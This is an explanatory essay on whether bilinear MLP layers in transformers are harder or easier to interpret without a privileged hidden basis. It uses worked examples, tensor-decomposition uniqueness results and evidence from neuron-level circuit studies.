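# Whether bilinear layers are harder or easier to interpret without a privileged hidden basis

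## Gated layers, hidden units and the question in dispute

A bilinear layer is a part of a neural network that computes two linear projections of its input, multiplies them element by element, and maps the products linearly to its output. It differs from the gated layers in most published large language models only in having no activation function. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into computations a person can follow, disagree about whether this difference makes the layer easier or harder to interpret. The disagreement is about the layer's hidden units and whether an analyst needs them at all.

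### The MLP block in three versions

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, alternates between attention blocks and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, also called feed-forward blocks. Attention blocks move information between positions in a text. An MLP block works on each position separately. It takes the vector x that represents the text at that position and computes a vector y of the same length, which the network adds to x. Sharkey (2023) states in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* that MLP blocks contain about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, so an account of a language model that omits them is missing most of the model.

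Inside the block, a weight matrix W sends x to an intermediate vector, usually a longer one. A nonlinear operation acts on that vector, and an output matrix P brings the result back to the original length. A hidden unit, or neuron, is one coordinate of the intermediate vector after the nonlinear operation and before P. In the baseline model of *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020), x has 768 coordinates and the intermediate vector has 3,072. Gated layers have a second input matrix, V, so Shazeer cut their hidden units to 2,048 to keep the number of parameters equal.

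Hidden unit a of a gated layer has two input vectors, w_a and v_a, which are rows of W and V, and one output vector, p_a, which is a column of P. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) studies a model that learns to report its own neurons' activations. It identifies a neuron by the same three vectors but measures the neuron's activation only at the gate, not at the product.

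This worked example uses an input with two coordinates, x = (2, 1), and a layer with two hidden units, where w₁ = (1, 1), w₂ = (1, −3), v₁ = (1, −1), v₂ = (0, −2), p₁ = (1, 1) and p₂ = (1, −1). The two projections are Wx = (3, −1) and Vx = (1, −2). The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and the Swish function, swish(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is a smoothed ReLU. Without bias terms, the three layers give the following results.

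| Layer | Formula | Hidden units | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | y = P max(0, Wx) | (3, 0) | (3, 3) |
| Bilinear | y = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)) | (3, 2) | (5, 1) |
| SwiGLU | y = P((Wx) ⊙ swish(Vx)) | (2.19, 0.24) | (2.43, 1.95) |

The symbol ⊙ stands for the element-by-element product. (Shazeer applies Swish to the W projection instead of the V projection, which only swaps the names of the two matrices.) The difference is clearest in the second hidden unit. ReLU sets it to zero because its projection is negative. In the bilinear layer, two negative projections multiply to 2. In SwiGLU, Swish shrinks one of them so much that the product is small.

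Multiplying out the products removes the hidden units from the bilinear layer's formula. For every input, the first output is x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + 5x₂² and the second is x₁² + 2x₁x₂ − 7x₂². The ReLU layer has no such single expression. Near x = (2, 1), where the second unit is off, both outputs equal x₁ + x₂. Near x = (4, 1), where both units are on, the outputs are 2x₁ − 2x₂ and 4x₂. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) describes the general case, in which a ReLU layer cuts the input space into convex regions and computes a different affine function in each. Two units give at most four regions, but the number grows quickly with more units, and an analyst needs the hidden units to know which region an input is in.

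### Features, and why neurons often fail to match them

Researchers study hidden units to find out what a network represents. A feature is usually understood as a direction in activation space that stands for something the network represents. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", which suggests that there are directions for gender and royalty. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) concede that a feature is hard to define satisfactorily. They propose that it is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they admit that this definition is slightly circular. It also defines features in terms of neurons, which makes it awkward to use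 when the question is whether a layer's neurons are meaningful units.

Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that are not orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues produced it deliberately by training a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active together, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the network stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. The features interfere a little in this arrangement, but they rarely occur together, so the interference adds less error than dropping three of them would.

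A unit or direction is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition is the usual explanation for such neurons, but it cannot be the only one. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token (a word or piece of a word). The prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.8) if the neuron fires for one feature and ln 2 (about 0.7) if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. They concluded that changing the architecture will not produce language models in which every neuron responds to just one thing. This should lower expectations of any layer,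 including bilinear ones.

Their own remedy was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It approximates an activation vector h by b + Σᵢ fᵢ(h)dᵢ, where b is a constant vector, the dᵢ are the dictionary's directions, and most of the coefficients fᵢ(h) are zero for any given h. Bricken and colleagues trained such networks on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, and studied a dictionary of 4,096 directions in detail. They judged those directions much easier to interpret than the neurons. However, the sum only approximates the activations, and the dictionary depends on the text used to produce them.

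### Where bilinear layers came from

Bilinear layers are older than the transformer. In *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (2016), Dauphin and colleagues introduced the gated linear unit, which multiplies two linear projections after applying a sigmoid to one of them. They also suggested omitting the sigmoid, called the result a bilinear layer, and credited the idea to language models that Mnih and Hinton published in 2007. In 2020, Shazeer tested both versions in the transformer's MLP block, along with SwiGLU and other variants, and found that the bilinear version performed better than ReLU and slightly worse than SwiGLU. He was interested only in performance and didn't explain why gated layers work, crediting "divine benevolence" instead.

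Sharkey proposed bilinear layers in 2023 to aid interpretability, because they allow an algebraic expansion that earlier work could do only for small transformers without MLP blocks. The expansion writes a model's complete computation as a sum of separate paths from input to output, and no one could carry it through an activation function. A bilinear layer needs only linear operations and a three-way array of weights, the bilinear tensor, so the same expansion works for it.

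### Two views

On one view, a bilinear layer has no activation function to single out its hidden coordinates, so there is little reason to expect any one hidden unit to represent something. An analyst then has to search for meaningful directions instead of inspecting the layer neuron by neuron.

On the opposing view, an analyst does not need to know what any hidden unit represents. Each output of the layer is an exact quadratic function of the input, with coefficients that follow from the weights, so the analyst can choose any input and output directions and calculate how they interact.

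Both views have a foothold in Sharkey's note. He argues for the algebra, but he also grants that the choice of directions in which to describe the two projections "will always be somewhat arbitrary", since linear maps do not imply a privileged basis. A privileged basis is a set of coordinate directions that the architecture or training singles out, so that there is reason to examine those directions before others. (The element-by-element product also works one coordinate at a time, so it is not obvious that a bilinear layer lacks one in every sense.)

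The disagreement about bilinear layers begins with a more general question, whether a privileged basis is useful. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, consider it helpful because it gives the analyst particular directions to try first and so avoids the difficult search for a meaningful basis. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's activations with a computer program's memory. Reverse-engineering a program requires working out how its memory divides into variables, which is easier because processors operate on whole bytes, so a byte usually holds one thing. He argues that activation functions similarly encourage features to line up with neurons. Some recent evidence supports this position. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*,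 found that about a hundred MLP neurons suffice to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement, and that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from SAEs.

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, instead list the privileged neuron basis among the limitations of ordinary MLPs, because it prevents a change to a basis of features. In the worked example, the meaningful quantity might be the sum of the two hidden units. In the ReLU layer, the projections 3 and −1 add up to 2, while the hidden values 3 and 0 add up to 3. The sum of the projections therefore does not determine the sum of the units, and an analyst has to keep track of both neurons. In the bilinear layer, adding the projections before multiplying also gives the wrong sum, since (3 − 1)(1 − 2) is −2 and not 5. But the sum of the two units is x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + 5x₂², a quadratic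 function of the input just as each unit is. The same holds for any other mixture of the units, so an analyst can describe the mixture directly without losing anything.

These positions are less opposed than they look. In both papers, Elhage and colleagues say that a privileged basis makes it plausible, but does not guarantee, that features align with neurons. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) likewise says that a privileged axis need not be monosemantic, meaning that it need not respond to only one thing. If features mostly sit on neurons, a privileged basis means there is no need to search for them, but if they mostly lie between neurons, the activation function ties the analysis to the wrong coordinates. *Softmax Linear Units* also allows an exception for networks that can be rewritten without reference to their intermediate activations, but says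 that the nonlinear structure of MLP layers rules this out. That seems right for layers with an activation function, but it is false for bilinear layers, which are also MLP layers. The dispute is then over whether a person can use the rewritten form.

### What would count as interpretable

Whether bilinear layers are harder or easier to interpret depends on what one asks of a description. One possible requirement is that it give the layer's output exactly for every input. Pearce and colleagues claim that their decomposition of bilinear layers does this, and contrast it with SAEs, which leave an unexplained error term.

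An exact description of a layer is of little use unless it has a manageable number of parts. A quadratic function of 768 inputs has 295,296 distinct coefficients, so 768 outputs require about 227 million. A gated layer of the size Shazeer used has only some 4.7 million weights, so multiplying out the layer can make its description longer while keeping it correct. The parts must also be ones a person can understand. Bricken and colleagues give a usable test of this for features. A feature passes if one can say when it is active, on varied data, and what effect it has downstream, and the two accounts agree.

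The last consideration is independence from a dataset. A description fitted to a sample of text may fail on inputs unlike the sample, and those inputs may matter most for safety. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) makes a related criticism of ordinary SAEs, that one cannot interpret their directions without looking at inputs, whereas one can analyse a polynomial from its coefficients alone.

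The raw matrices W, V and P already meet two of these four demands, since they are exact and do not depend on a dataset after training, but no one considers a layer understood for that reason alone. SAEs give more readable parts but are less exact and more dependent on data. Anyone arguing for bilinear layers therefore has to show that their algebra also leads to parts that are few and clear enough to read, and anyone arguing against them has to show that named hidden units would have supplied such parts.

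## What makes a hidden basis privileged, and how much of that a bilinear layer loses

The claim that a bilinear layer has no privileged basis can mean several things, at least one of them false, so this section distinguishes three properties. A layer's hidden operation is coordinate-wise if it acts on each hidden coordinate separately, so that rotating the hidden space changes what the layer computes. A layer's units are unique if no other set of the same number of units computes the same function. A layer's features are aligned if training has placed them on the hidden coordinates, so that individual units represent something.

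In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues use word embeddings to explain the absence of a privileged basis. Applying any invertible matrix M to the embedding and M⁻¹ to the weights that come next gives the same model with completely different coordinates, so there is no reason to study any particular coordinate. An activation function "breaks the symmetry" because it acts on the coordinates one at a time, which is the coordinate-wise property. They treat alignment separately, because a privileged basis encourages it but does not guarantee it. They call a representation basis-aligned if every feature direction is a coordinate direction, and partially basis-aligned if each feature direction involves only a few coordinates.

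Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, start from the same contrast. In a network of two linear layers, the second layer can undo any rotation O of the hidden vector by applying O⁻¹, so a single hidden unit could represent anything. They then test whether rotation matters in trained networks and whether separate training runs produce the same neurons.

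Neither paper distinguishes uniqueness from the coordinate-wise property, and the distinction matters little for ReLU layers. The output of a ReLU layer bends along each plane w_a · x = 0, where unit a switches on, so someone who knew only the function could usually find the units' input directions from the bends. A quadratic function has no bends, so a bilinear layer can have one property without the other.

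### The product still acts on coordinates

In the previous section's example, the projections at x = (2, 1) were (3, −1) and (1, −2). The hidden units were 3 and 2, and the outputs were their sum, 5, and their difference, 1. Rotating both projections by 45 degrees before multiplying changes the hidden units to 6 and −1. Their sum is still 5, and it stays correct for every input because it is the dot product of the two projections, which rotation preserves.

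No output matrix can recover the other output from the new units. As functions of the input, these units are 2x₂(x₁ + x₂) and (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ − 3x₂), and the target output is x₁² + 2x₁x₂ − 7x₂². Matching the x₁² term requires a weight of 1 on the second unit, and matching the x₁x₂ term then requires a weight of 3 on the first. With those weights, the coefficient of x₂² is 9 instead of −7. In a linear network, by contrast, the next layer could undo any rotation.

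Mixing the two projections in different ways does not help either. Suppose a new unit multiplies one mixture of the coordinates of Wx by another mixture of the coordinates of Vx. Multiplying out gives a term for every pair of coordinates, including pairs the original layer never multiplies, such as the first coordinate of Wx and the second of Vx. If the two projections can take any values, those terms vanish only when each mixture consists of a single coordinate, the same one in both. Apart from reordering the units, the only changes left are swapping w_a and v_a, or multiplying them by nonzero numbers s and t while dividing p_a by st. A unit's sign and size are therefore arbitrary, but the list of products is otherwise unchanged.

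A bilinear layer is therefore coordinate-wise, so its hidden basis is privileged by the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition*. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion using gauge symmetry, the freedom to insert a matrix and its inverse between two parts of a model. It lists the element-by-element product among the operations that remove this freedom.

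Sharkey remarks that linear maps imply no privileged basis, which is true of W and V separately. He describes a bilinear layer as a "modifier vector" Wx rescaling the coordinates of a vector Vx, and he suggests describing V by its left singular vectors, which are perpendicular directions in the hidden space. As he says, we are free to choose those directions. But the rescaling multiplies each hidden coordinate by its own factor, so the hidden coordinates remain in his formula whichever directions we choose.

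### One function, many sets of units

The argument about mixtures assumes that the two projections can vary independently. In a layer, both are projections of the same x, which allows alternatives that the argument does not rule out.

Take a layer with two inputs and one output, y = x₁² + x₂². The obvious units are x₁² and x₂². But for any angle θ,

(x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ)² + (−x₁ sin θ + x₂ cos θ)² = x₁² + x₂²,

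so the squares of any rotated pair of coordinates also serve. At 45 degrees the units are ½(x₁ + x₂)² and ½(x₁ − x₂)², which at x = (2, 1) are 4.5 and 0.5 instead of 4 and 1. Both pairs add up to 5. There is a continuum of such pairs, and nothing in the function favours one of them.

If we add a second output, x₁² + 2x₂², and keep two units, both outputs must be combinations of those units. Subtracting the first output from the second gives x₂², and subtracting the second from twice the first gives x₁², so x₁² and x₂² must also be combinations of the units. Each unit therefore has the form αx₁² + βx₂². If every unit must be a square, as it is when W and V are equal, then α or β must be zero, because the square of a sum would contain an x₁x₂ term. In that case, the second output leaves the axes as the only possible directions for the units.

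A bilinear layer can also multiply two different projections, which again allows more than one choice of hidden units. For example, one unit can be q = (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂) = x₁² − x₂², which is not a square, and the other can be s = x₁². The outputs are then 2s − q and 3s − 2q. At x = (2, 1), q = 3 and s = 4, so the outputs are 5 and 6, as required. With suitable output weights, (x₁ − tx₂)(x₁ + tx₂) can replace q for any nonzero t.

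This would mislead someone who reads the layer unit by unit. With the units x₁² and x₂², the layer seems to process its two inputs separately. With q and s, no unit depends on x₂ alone, and one unit is zero whenever the two inputs have equal magnitude. But the two layers give identical outputs on every input, so no experiment on inputs and outputs could show which description is right.

### Why two inputs exaggerate the freedom

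With two inputs, a quadratic expression factorises into two real linear factors unless it is always positive or always negative away from zero, so many such expressions could be computed by a single hidden unit. With more inputs, few quadratic expressions factorise this way.

For example, a layer with three inputs might have two units, (x₁ − x₃)(x₁ + x₃) and (x₂ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), each with its own output. Any alternative unit must be a combination of these two, so it has the form αx₁² + βx₂² − (α + β)x₃². This factorises, as a unit must, only if one of the three coefficients is zero. That allows the two original units and one other, x₁² − x₂² = (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂). Any two of these three products can serve as the layer's units, so there are three possible choices rather than a continuum.

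With four inputs and the units x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, even those alternatives disappear. No combination that contains both products factorises into a single product, so the function determines the units completely.

The reasoning extends to wider layers. Suppose a layer has r units, and that its r output vectors are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others), as are its 2r input vectors. Because the output vectors are independent, the outputs determine the value of every unit, and any other r units that compute the same function must be combinations of the original ones. Because the input vectors are independent, no combination of two or more units reduces to a single product, so the units are unique. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, this elementary proof covers up to 2,048 units.

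Counting parameters leads to the same conclusion. Each hidden unit has one free parameter for every coordinate of its three vectors, minus two because the vectors can be rescaled against one another without changing what the unit computes. The layer computes a quadratic map, and the space of such maps has one dimension for each combination of an output and a pair of inputs (including an input paired with itself). If the units together have more free parameters than this space has dimensions, some parameters can change without changing the layer's function.

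| Inputs | Outputs | Units | Free parameters | Dimension of the space of quadratic maps | Sets of units that give a typical function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 6 | A two-parameter family |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 12 | Three |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 20 | One |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 11,008 | 1.35 × 10⁸ | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | Not established |

The last row has the proportions of a large language model's layers, with far more units than the elementary proof covers. At that width, the count guarantees a continuum of alternatives only above about 2.8 million units.

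### What is known about wide layers

Mathematicians have studied a closely related problem for decades. The weights of a bilinear layer form a three-way array with entries Σₐ P_ka W_ai V_aj, where k labels the output, i and j label the inputs, and each hidden unit a contributes one term. A sum of such terms is a rank decomposition if no shorter sum gives the same array. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out that a bilinear layer's hidden units are a decomposition of this kind.

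For a matrix, which is a two-way array, such decompositions are never unique once the rank is two or more. That is the freedom Brown and colleagues described in linear networks. Three-way arrays behave differently, and *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) calls attention to how sharp the contrast is. Kruskal's theorem gives a condition under which a three-way decomposition is unique up to the order of its terms. Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz (2026), in *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions*, state it with the Kruskal rank of a set of vectors, which is the largest number k such that every k of the vectors are linearly independent. If the vectors p_a, w_a and v_a have Kruskal ranks k_p, k_w and k_v, a decomposition with r terms is unique whenever

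2r ≤ k_p + k_w + k_v − 2.

A set of vectors with 4,096 coordinates has a Kruskal rank of at most 4,096. The right-hand side is therefore at most 12,286, so the condition can hold for at most 6,143 units. With 11,008 units the left-hand side is 22,016, so the condition fails whatever the weights are.

Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so its failure does not show that other decompositions exist. Results about generic arrays guarantee uniqueness at much higher ranks. "Generic" means all arrays of a given rank except a negligible set, so weights drawn at random would qualify with probability one. *On generic identifiability of 3-tensors of small rank* (2011) shows that a generic array of rank k has a unique decomposition if k ≤ ab/4, where a and b are two of its side lengths and both are powers of two. Since 4,096 is a power of two, the bound is about 4.2 million, hundreds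 of times more than 11,008. In *An algorithm for generic and low-rank specific identifiability of complex tensors*, Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven (2014) checked every array format with fewer than 15,000 entries by computer. Apart from a few listed exceptions, they found that generic arrays have unique decompositions at every rank below that of a typical array of the same format. Their method can also certify that some individual decompositions are unique, including one of rank 7 for a 5 × 5 × 5 array, where Kruskal's condition applies only up to rank 6.

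The layer's function does not determine the three-way array. If it did, these theorems would almost settle the matter. W and V have separate axes in the array, but both matrices receive the same x, so swapping i and j does not change the output. The function therefore depends only on the symmetrised array, the average of the original and its swapped version.

In the worked example, the units were (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) and (x₁ − 3x₂)(−2x₂). We can keep the first unit, replace the second with 2x₁(3x₁ − x₂), and change the output vectors to p₁ = (−5, 7) and p₂ = (1, −1) without changing the layer's output on any input. At x = (2, 1), for example, the new units equal 3 and 20, and the outputs are still 20 − 15 = 5 and 21 − 20 = 1. Yet Kruskal's condition holds for the original layer, since all three Kruskal ranks are 2 and 2 × 2 ≤ 6 − 2.

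The two layers have different arrays, so there is no contradiction. For the first output, the original array has rows (1, −3) and (1, 5), and the new one has rows (1, 3) and (−5, 5). In both, the off-diagonal entries add up to −2, the coefficient of x₁x₂, and the function depends on those entries only through their sum. Kruskal's theorem rules out other units for the original array, but the alternative units belong to a different array with the same symmetric part.

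For this reason, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compare models by their symmetrised arrays instead of their weights. Their measure, tensor similarity, equals 1 exactly when two models compute the same function up to a positive factor. The two layers just described have a tensor similarity of 1, but their raw weights have a cosine similarity of 0.26.

Applying Kruskal's theorem directly to the symmetrised array doesn't work. Each unit contributes two terms, which swap w_a and v_a but share the output vector p_a, so k_p falls to 1. With 2r terms, the condition becomes 4r ≤ k_w + k_v − 1, which can never hold because k_w and k_v are each at most 2r.

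The closest established subject is the simultaneous decomposition of several quadratic forms into squares, which corresponds to a layer whose W and V are equal. Even for this case, *On complex and real identifiability of tensors* (2018) reports that mathematicians have no complete list of the cases in which typical arrays decompose uniquely. A layer with distinct W and V is less closely related to this subject, because its units are products rather than squares. No theorem discussed here covers the symmetrised array of a layer with 11,008 units, and it is unclear whether one exists elsewhere.

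That leaves the parameter count as the main evidence. The space of quadratic maps has about 250 dimensions for every free parameter, so a change of hidden units would have to satisfy far more equations than it has numbers to adjust. This suggests that a wide layer has no continuous freedom beyond rescaling, but it is not a proof. *On the generic and typical ranks of 3-tensors* (2008) makes the reason precise for arrays without symmetrisation. The set of decompositions of a generic array has a dimension equal to the number of free parameters minus the number of independent directions in which changing them moves the array. Even with a surplus of dimensions, this difference can be above zero if many parameter changes move the array in the same directions. A difference of zero only means that the number of alternatives is finite, as in the example with three inputs.

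Trained weights might also be exceptional. If two units share the same vector w, their joint contribution is (w · x) times a linear function of x, and their vectors v and p can be mixed as freely as in a linear network. Pairs of units that nearly share a vector would leave nearly as much freedom. Matching a layer's behaviour on real data also constrains its weights less than matching it on all inputs. By the same count, however, the large layer's parameters would outnumber the constraints only if the inputs lay in a subspace of about 150 dimensions or fewer.

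The function a wide bilinear layer computes probably determines its hidden units, either uniquely or up to a limited number of alternatives. The two-input examples allow more freedom because they have few inputs and few outputs. The same freedom returns when an analyst looks at only one output direction of a large layer, because a single quadratic function of many inputs can always be decomposed into products in a continuum of ways.

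### Whether training aligns features with units

The units in a unique set could still mean nothing to a person. Whether features align with those units has to be tested, and most of the evidence comes from image networks with ordinary activation functions.

Brown and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to 92 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. They applied a random rotation to the first layer's values before the activation function, froze that layer, and retrained everything after it. They then repeated this for each later layer in turn. Despite the retraining, accuracy fell about as far as it did when they replaced the frozen layers with untrained ones. This confirms that activation functions make the choice of basis matter for performance. It shows that a random basis is much worse than the one training finds, but not that single neurons stand for features.

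The same paper also compared networks trained from different random starting points. It matched each neuron in one network with a neuron in the other to maximize the total covariance of their activations. Agreement was far from the near-perfect level expected if training always produced the same neurons in a different order, and making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly changed it. At all but the smallest widths, two trained networks agreed less than two untrained ones. Agreement rose substantially only when the second network used frozen copies of the first network's early blocks.

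*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports a result more favourable to neurons. It compares image networks that differ in their starting points, architecture or training data, and rotates one network's activations by varying degrees to test whether the match worsens. The original coordinates matched better than chance, in deep layers as well as early ones. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because neurons can match better than randomly rotated directions and still match poorly. Brown and colleagues also compared trained networks with untrained ones, which are a harder baseline because training has not disturbed their coordinates. Together the results suggest that training favours some coordinates but does not produce the same neurons in every network.

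Agreement between runs is only indirect evidence of alignment, because two networks may learn different features and still each align them with their own neurons. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tests alignment more directly by checking whether activations cluster around privileged directions or avoid them. It extends the idea of a privileged basis to any directions that the network's operations treat differently from their surroundings.

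There appears to be no published measurement of either kind for trained bilinear layers. The closest result is in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024), where Pearce, Dooms and colleagues trained bilinear image classifiers several times and found that the most important eigenvectors for each digit had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between runs. But any set of hidden units that computes the same function would give the same eigenvectors, so their stability is no evidence about the units. Repeating the matching experiment on the hidden products would also require ignoring their signs, which are arbitrary in a bilinear layer.

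There is still some theoretical reason to expect alignment, because different weights can compute the same function and training can favor some of them over others. Many training procedures include weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. A layer that computes the outputs x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + 2x₂² from the units x₁² and x₂² has a sum of at least 8.9, while one that uses the units (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂) and x₁² has a sum of at least 15.2. If x₁ and x₂ are features of the input, weight decay therefore favors the layer that gives each feature its own unit. With the single output x₁² + x₂², every rotated pair of squares has the same penalty, so weight decay doesn't favor any of them. It is unknown how often trained layers resemble one case or the other.

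### What a bilinear layer can lose

A bilinear layer still has a privileged hidden basis in the sense that one cannot rotate its hidden space as one can rotate a word embedding. The element-by-element product prevents such a rotation, just as an activation function would.

A bilinear layer with few inputs or outputs has no privileged hidden basis, because different sets of hidden units can compute the same function. This is most likely to occur in toy models and small classifiers, where an interpretation of the units may describe an accident of training. It is possible but unlikely in wide layers.

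It could also mean that removing the activation function makes training less likely to align features with individual units. This meaning matters most to someone who hopes to read a language model neuron by neuron, and it is the one without direct evidence. The algebra can't provide that evidence because it only shows which sets of units could compute a function. Whether a person can make sense of the set that training finds depends on the data and the training procedure.

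## The case that losing privileged units makes a layer harder to interpret

The worry about bilinear layers amounts to the following argument.

- To understand a layer, an analyst needs a finite list of parts to examine one at a time.
- A privileged basis supplies such a list at no cost, because the hidden units are the parts.
- The hidden units of a bilinear layer are not privileged.
- An analyst of a bilinear layer therefore has to search for parts before interpretation can begin.

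This argument is a reconstruction. The claims about parts and privileged bases come from Olah's essay on variables and from *Softmax Linear Units*, which are both mainly about layers with activation functions. Sharkey calls the choice of directions in bilinear layers somewhat arbitrary, which is close to the claim made here, but he still recommends these layers.

### Why an analyst needs parts

Olah argues that nobody can understand a network by checking its behaviour region by region, because the volume of its input space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. He compares this to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where a programmer avoids the same problem by reading the code, which is far shorter than a table of everything the program could do. But the programmer can't interpret a line such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for, and by the same analogy, an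 analyst can't interpret a network's weights without first breaking its activations into pieces that make sense independently. *Softmax Linear Units* describes the benefit of this decomposition as the difference between understanding N features and understanding a volume of order exp(N). For example, 100 features that can each be present or absent have about 10³⁰ possible combinations.

An analyst almost certainly needs parts of some kind, but they don't have to be hidden units. Olah, like Elhage and colleagues, makes an exception for networks that an analyst can describe through their inputs and outputs alone, such as transformers that consist only of attention blocks. He also thinks reverse-engineering a network without readable neurons would be much harder rather than impossible. A bilinear layer might have other parts, such as the eigenvectors of its output directions. How much a layer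 loses without privileged units therefore depends on how well hidden units serve as a list of parts in ordinary layers.

### What neuron-level analysis achieves in gated models

The most favourable evidence comes from Arora and colleagues, who worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, a SwiGLU model with about 459,000 hidden units. They tested subject-verb agreement with pairs of openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", which call for "are" and "is", and measured the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms. Using 300 pairs, they ranked neurons by their estimated contribution to this difference. On 40 new pairs, keeping about 200 of the highest-ranked neurons and fixing all the others at their average activations was enough to preserve nearly the whole difference. Fixing those 200 neurons instead removed nearly all of it.

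Arora and colleagues also repeated the analysis on the coordinates of each MLP layer's output, after the matrix P. These coordinates contain the result of the same computation but have no privileged basis, and circuits built from them had to be about 100 times larger to perform as well as circuits built from hidden units. They suggest that hidden units work better because the element-wise nonlinearity privileges them. That may be right, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of the activation function, because a SwiGLU layer also multiplies its two projections coordinate by coordinate, as a bilinear layer does.

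Their method of ranking neurons treats every gated layer as bilinear. Swish multiplies its input z by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For each layer input x, they hold this factor fixed at its current value s_a, which turns hidden unit a into s_a(w_a · x)(v_a · x). They then multiply each neuron's activation by the gradient of the score with respect to that activation. Multiplying the gradient of a product of two readings by the input gives twice the product, so they halve any gradient that passes through such a product. In a bilinear layer, s_a is always 1, so the method doesn't need the approximation of holding it fixed. They tested only models with activation functions, so it is an open question whether the method would find equally small circuits in models with bilinear layers.

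A small circuit can still be hard to read. To examine this, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found 257 neurons with large contributions. Each neuron already had a description from earlier work, in which one language model wrote 20 candidates and another tested how well each predicted the neuron's activations. The researchers picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer in the expected way for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. For most of a set of 50 similar questions, rescaling one neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

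This is good evidence that some neurons in a SwiGLU model have a meaning and a matching effect. But the 23 neurons are less than a tenth of the 257, and Arora and colleagues selected them because their descriptions made sense. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), uses a language model to summarise the descriptions of groups of neurons, and repeats the analysis on a larger model, Qwen3 32B.

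### Reading a gated neuron from its weights

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) classifies neurons without running the model on any text. Gerstner and Schütze compute the cosine similarities between a neuron's two input vectors and its output vector, and count a similarity as substantial if its absolute value exceeds 0.5. If the output vector resembles an input vector, the neuron reinforces or removes something it detects.

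They applied this to 12 gated models. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons write to a direction close to one they read, and the share reaches about half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80 percent of these are called conditional enrichment neurons. In these neurons, the output vector p_a resembles w_a, and the gate vector v_a is roughly perpendicular to both. When v_a · x is clearly positive, the neuron reinforces whatever amount of w_a is present.

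Gerstner and Schütze combined this classification with the texts that most strongly activate each of six neurons in OLMo-7B. One neuron promotes the word "well", and its largest activation in their sample is on "Oh", in a passage that continues "Oh, well". Its two input vectors differ considerably, but both detect evidence for "well". They call this double checking and explain it geometrically. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with (1, 1). A neuron that uses both as input vectors has two positive readings in only a quarter of the plane, while one that uses the same vector twice has them in half of it. The first neuron can therefore detect the combination more precisely.

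The six examples don't show how many neurons are readable. Gerstner and Schütze say that they chose neurons they expected to be interpretable, all from the last few layers, and that their readings may not carry over to polysemantic neurons or earlier layers. The classification of weights covers every neuron, but it describes how a neuron's input relates to its output, not what either means.

### Neurons that resist description

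A privileged basis does not always supply interpretable parts without further work. In blinded tests for *Softmax Linear Units*, people could quickly form a clear hypothesis about only 35 percent of the neurons in ordinary transformers. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* treats polysemantic neurons as one of the main obstacles to reading weights directly, because their contribution depends on context.

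If a layer represents features in superposition, no basis, privileged or not, can give each feature its own coordinate. Analysts then have to look for units other than neurons in an ordinary layer too. Compared with an ordinary layer, a bilinear layer therefore loses at most the neurons that an activation function would have made readable.

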